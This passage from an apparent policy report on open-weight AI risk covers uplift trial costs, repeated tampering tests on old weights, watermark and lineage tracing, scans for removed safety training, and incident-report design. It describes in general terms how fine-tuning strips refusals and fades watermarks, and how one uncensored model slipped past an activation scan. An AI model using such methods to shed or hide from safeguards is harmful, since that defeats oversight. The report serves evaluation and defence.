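| An easier intermediate step (invented) | 40% and 60% | 103 |

Hong and colleagues planned for about 75 people per group, close to the formula's result. With four groups of 470 people and the same 156 hours per person, a trial would take about 293,000 hours. At an assumed $20 an hour, participants' pay alone would be $5.9 million. Detecting the smaller difference between the released and fine-tuned versions would take 14,000 people and about $44 million in pay, so probably no one will run that trial.

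Researchers can get more information from fewer people by scoring partial progress, as Hong and colleagues recommend. Hacking trials cost even less. Yu and colleagues' study of experienced hackers lasted eight hours and paid participants roughly $150 each. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation in scores takes about 69 people per group, so paying participants in four groups would cost around $41,000. Setting up the network and recruiting skilled people would cost more, but this is the uplift trial to run first.

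Harmless biology tasks are a poor way to test the effect of removing a model's refusals, because the released model already helps with most of them. Researchers could instead fine-tune a model on ordinary laboratory methods and measure whether this improves novices' results on harmless work. That experiment would test the effect of extra training without creating a more dangerous model.

Laboratory trials are too slow for a two-week review before release. They are mainly useful for showing which benchmark scores correspond to real uplift, so that later reviews can rely on the benchmarks. If a large gain in score produced no gain in participants' results, developers could set less restrictive thresholds.

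### Testing old weights again

Open weights suit repeated testing because a downloaded copy never changes. If a model proves more dangerous in a later test, the cause must be better attacks or tools. Casper and colleagues say researchers poorly understand how far simple modifications can raise a model's ability above its advertised level.

A team could choose five older models and attack them every year, using both the original methods and the best new ones. Repeating the original attacks would show whether the test had changed. The team would also need private questions, since newer training data might contain the answers to public ones. TamperBench can run a set of attacks on a downloaded model from a single script, so most of the cost would be for computing.

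Suppose a model's highest score after tampering rises from 50 to 62 in two years, and a regulator considers 65 dangerous. A new model that scores 55 today could reach 67 in two years if its score rises by the same amount. This finding comes too late to stop the first model's release, but it is a reason to withhold the new model or strengthen defences sooner.

Tse and colleagues recommend new tests after a material change in a model's training, architecture, tools or form of release. The developer makes most of these changes. Testing every year would also catch improvements in attacks that other people publish.

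### What tracing can detect today

A watermark in a model's weights gives the model's text a statistical pattern that a detector can recognize, but fine-tuning weakens the pattern. In *OpenMarkX* (2025), the detector identified 43% of a watermarked model's texts after 300 steps of fine-tuning on mathematics and 17% after 1,500 steps, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Competing methods detected at most 8% after 1,500 steps.

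These rates are too low for most investigations. Suppose 100 texts in a collection of 10,000 come from the fine-tuned model. After 1,500 steps, the detector would find 17 of them and wrongly flag 99 others, so about 85% of its alarms would be false.

Researchers are developing more durable watermarks. *OpenStamp* (2026) tests its watermark against up to 2,500 steps of fine-tuning, and notes that a watermark can stay strong in general text while fading in answers to instructions. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) introduces the first watermark designed to survive when a model is merged with others. This work doesn't help with models that developers have already published without a watermark.

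Inferring a model's ancestry works better when investigators have its weights. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) compares small samples of a model's weights with those of 37 known originals. The tool takes about two minutes for a model with 7 billion parameters. It identified the parent of all 13 modified models in its main test and made no false match in 107 other comparisons. This matters because more than 60% of models on Hugging Face don't list a parent.

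Casper and colleagues warned that mapping a whole site would take millions of comparisons between pairs of models. Comparing each model only with known originals avoids most of that work. At two minutes per repository, 100 computers would take about 40 days to check the 2.9 million repositories on Hugging Face. But a false-match rate of 0.1% could produce thousands of errors, and a test of 107 comparisons can't rule out a rate that low.

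Other projects trace models with more complicated origins. Longpre and colleagues found that 7% of downloads go to models at least two rounds of modification from the original. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) tries to recover these chains from traces of each parent's training data. Weight comparisons can't reveal that a model was trained to imitate another model's answers. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) studied five models trained on DeepSeek R1's answers by comparing the words the models favored internally. The correct starting model was among the top two candidates every time, but this identifies the model that was trained on R1's answers, not R1 itself.

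Knowing a model's parent doesn't show whether its safeguards still work. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) describes a scan that measures how clearly a model's internal activity separates harmful requests from harmless ones. The scan takes 10 to 40 seconds and classified 10 of 14 models correctly. It missed an uncensored model that complied with 97% of harmful requests, because fine-tuning had left the internal pattern intact.

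Directly testing a sample of models would be more reliable. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), Sokhansanj's survey of 8,608 repositories, tested only 20 modified models. Messenger's test of 20 harmful requests took two to three minutes per model. At that speed, testing a random sample of 400 small uncensored models would take at most 20 hours and show what share actually comply with such requests, to within about five percentage points. Sampling is one practical answer to Casper and colleagues' question of how to evaluate thousands of models.

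Scans could also show whether removing models works. 10a Labs found that three accounts had made 52% of the compressed copies of uncensored models. One of those accounts, with 936 copies, has since disappeared from Hugging Face. Researchers could check how many of its copies are still available elsewhere. If most are gone, hosting sites could reduce the supply by acting against a few large accounts.

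The last provenance problem on the list is proof of training, a cryptographic way for a developer to show, for example, that it did not train on hazardous data. Casper and colleagues say that current methods require far too much computation for models with billions of parameters, and they expect these methods to be useful only in niche cases.

### What incident reports should record

Public incident databases depend heavily on news coverage. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, warns that they miss unreported cases and overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. Their totals are also a poor guide to trends. The AI Incident Database added 148 entries from May to July 2026, but Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, explains that some came from older reporting. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that the OECD's monitor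 groups news over a four-day window, so later articles about the same incident can create additional entries.

The report template in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) has fields for a model's name, version, release date, type and architecture. For an open-weight model, investigators should also record:

- whether anyone changed the weights, and by what general method
- whether the offender made the change or downloaded a modified copy
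- what evidence supports each answer

Existing entries show why this is hard. OECD's *Open-Source AI Models Exploited for Criminal Activities Due to Security Flaws* (2026) names Llama and Gemma and mentions removed safety features, but it covers thousands of models at once. The AI Incident Database's *OpenAI models* page describes a Chinese surveillance tool that investigators believe ran on Llama. OpenAI detected the tool when a developer allegedly used OpenAI's technology to debug the code, and the tool might otherwise never have appeared in any database.

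Incident reports should have an explicit "unknown" option. If investigators know that 10 of 100 incidents involved modified weights and 20 didn't, but can't tell for the other 70, the true share is between 10% and 80%. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) already marks unsupported details as missing. It also cites NASA's voluntary aviation reports, which NASA says can't be used to measure how often incidents happen overall.

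A random sample of police cases would avoid some of that bias. Forensic examiners could check the model files on devices seized in 200 cases of AI-generated child abuse images. That would show the share of cases involving fine-tuned models to within about seven percentage points. The sample would still miss offenders the police never catch, but it could help a government decide whether to act first against adapters or hosted services.

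### Dangerous tests, secrecy and privacy

A successful tampering test leaves evaluators with a dangerous model. They can work on isolated computers, limit access and delete the weights afterwards. They can also stop once the score reaches the level that would block the release, since a higher score wouldn't change the decision.

Some results are too hazardous to publish in full. An advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts reviewed Hong and colleagues' trial and authorized its publication. A team that runs tampering tests could publish the budget, the number of attempts and the range of scores, but give the methods only to a government institute. Secrecy makes errors harder to find, so a second team with access to the methods should repeat the test and say publicly whether its results agree.

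Developers who test their own models have a conflict of interest. Casper and colleagues warn that, without common tests, developers have an incentive to game evaluations with superficial safeguards. Companies also have little commercial reason to invest in robust safeguards, and some don't consistently protect good-faith researchers from legal action. Governments could require developers to give outside evaluators access to models before release and legal protection for their work.

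Tracing can threaten privacy if it identifies people as well as models. Casper and colleagues note that a watermark can be unique to a single copy of a model. A developer could then trace anonymous writing to the person who downloaded that copy, who might be a journalist or a dissident. Giving every copy the same watermark would reveal much less about that person. Tracing errors can also hurt people. Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation the worst mistake their tool could make, and the tool gives no firm result when the evidence is unclear.

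### What research is unlikely to settle

Attackers' intentions will remain largely unknown. Forum posts and police records show what some criminals say and what some have done, but not who would attempt an attack if a better model appeared. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* helps evaluators state which attacker they have in mind, but it doesn't help them estimate how many such people exist.

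Researchers can't count models that people fine-tune and keep private, and a few more years of records won't let them estimate how often rare catastrophes happen. Retesting old weights shows how fast attacks have improved, but that is only a guide to how fast they will improve in the future.

These unknowns matter only where they would change the decision. If a release is worthwhile at 10 attempts a year but not at 1,000, further tests of the model won't settle whether to release it. That depends on how much risk the public should bear.
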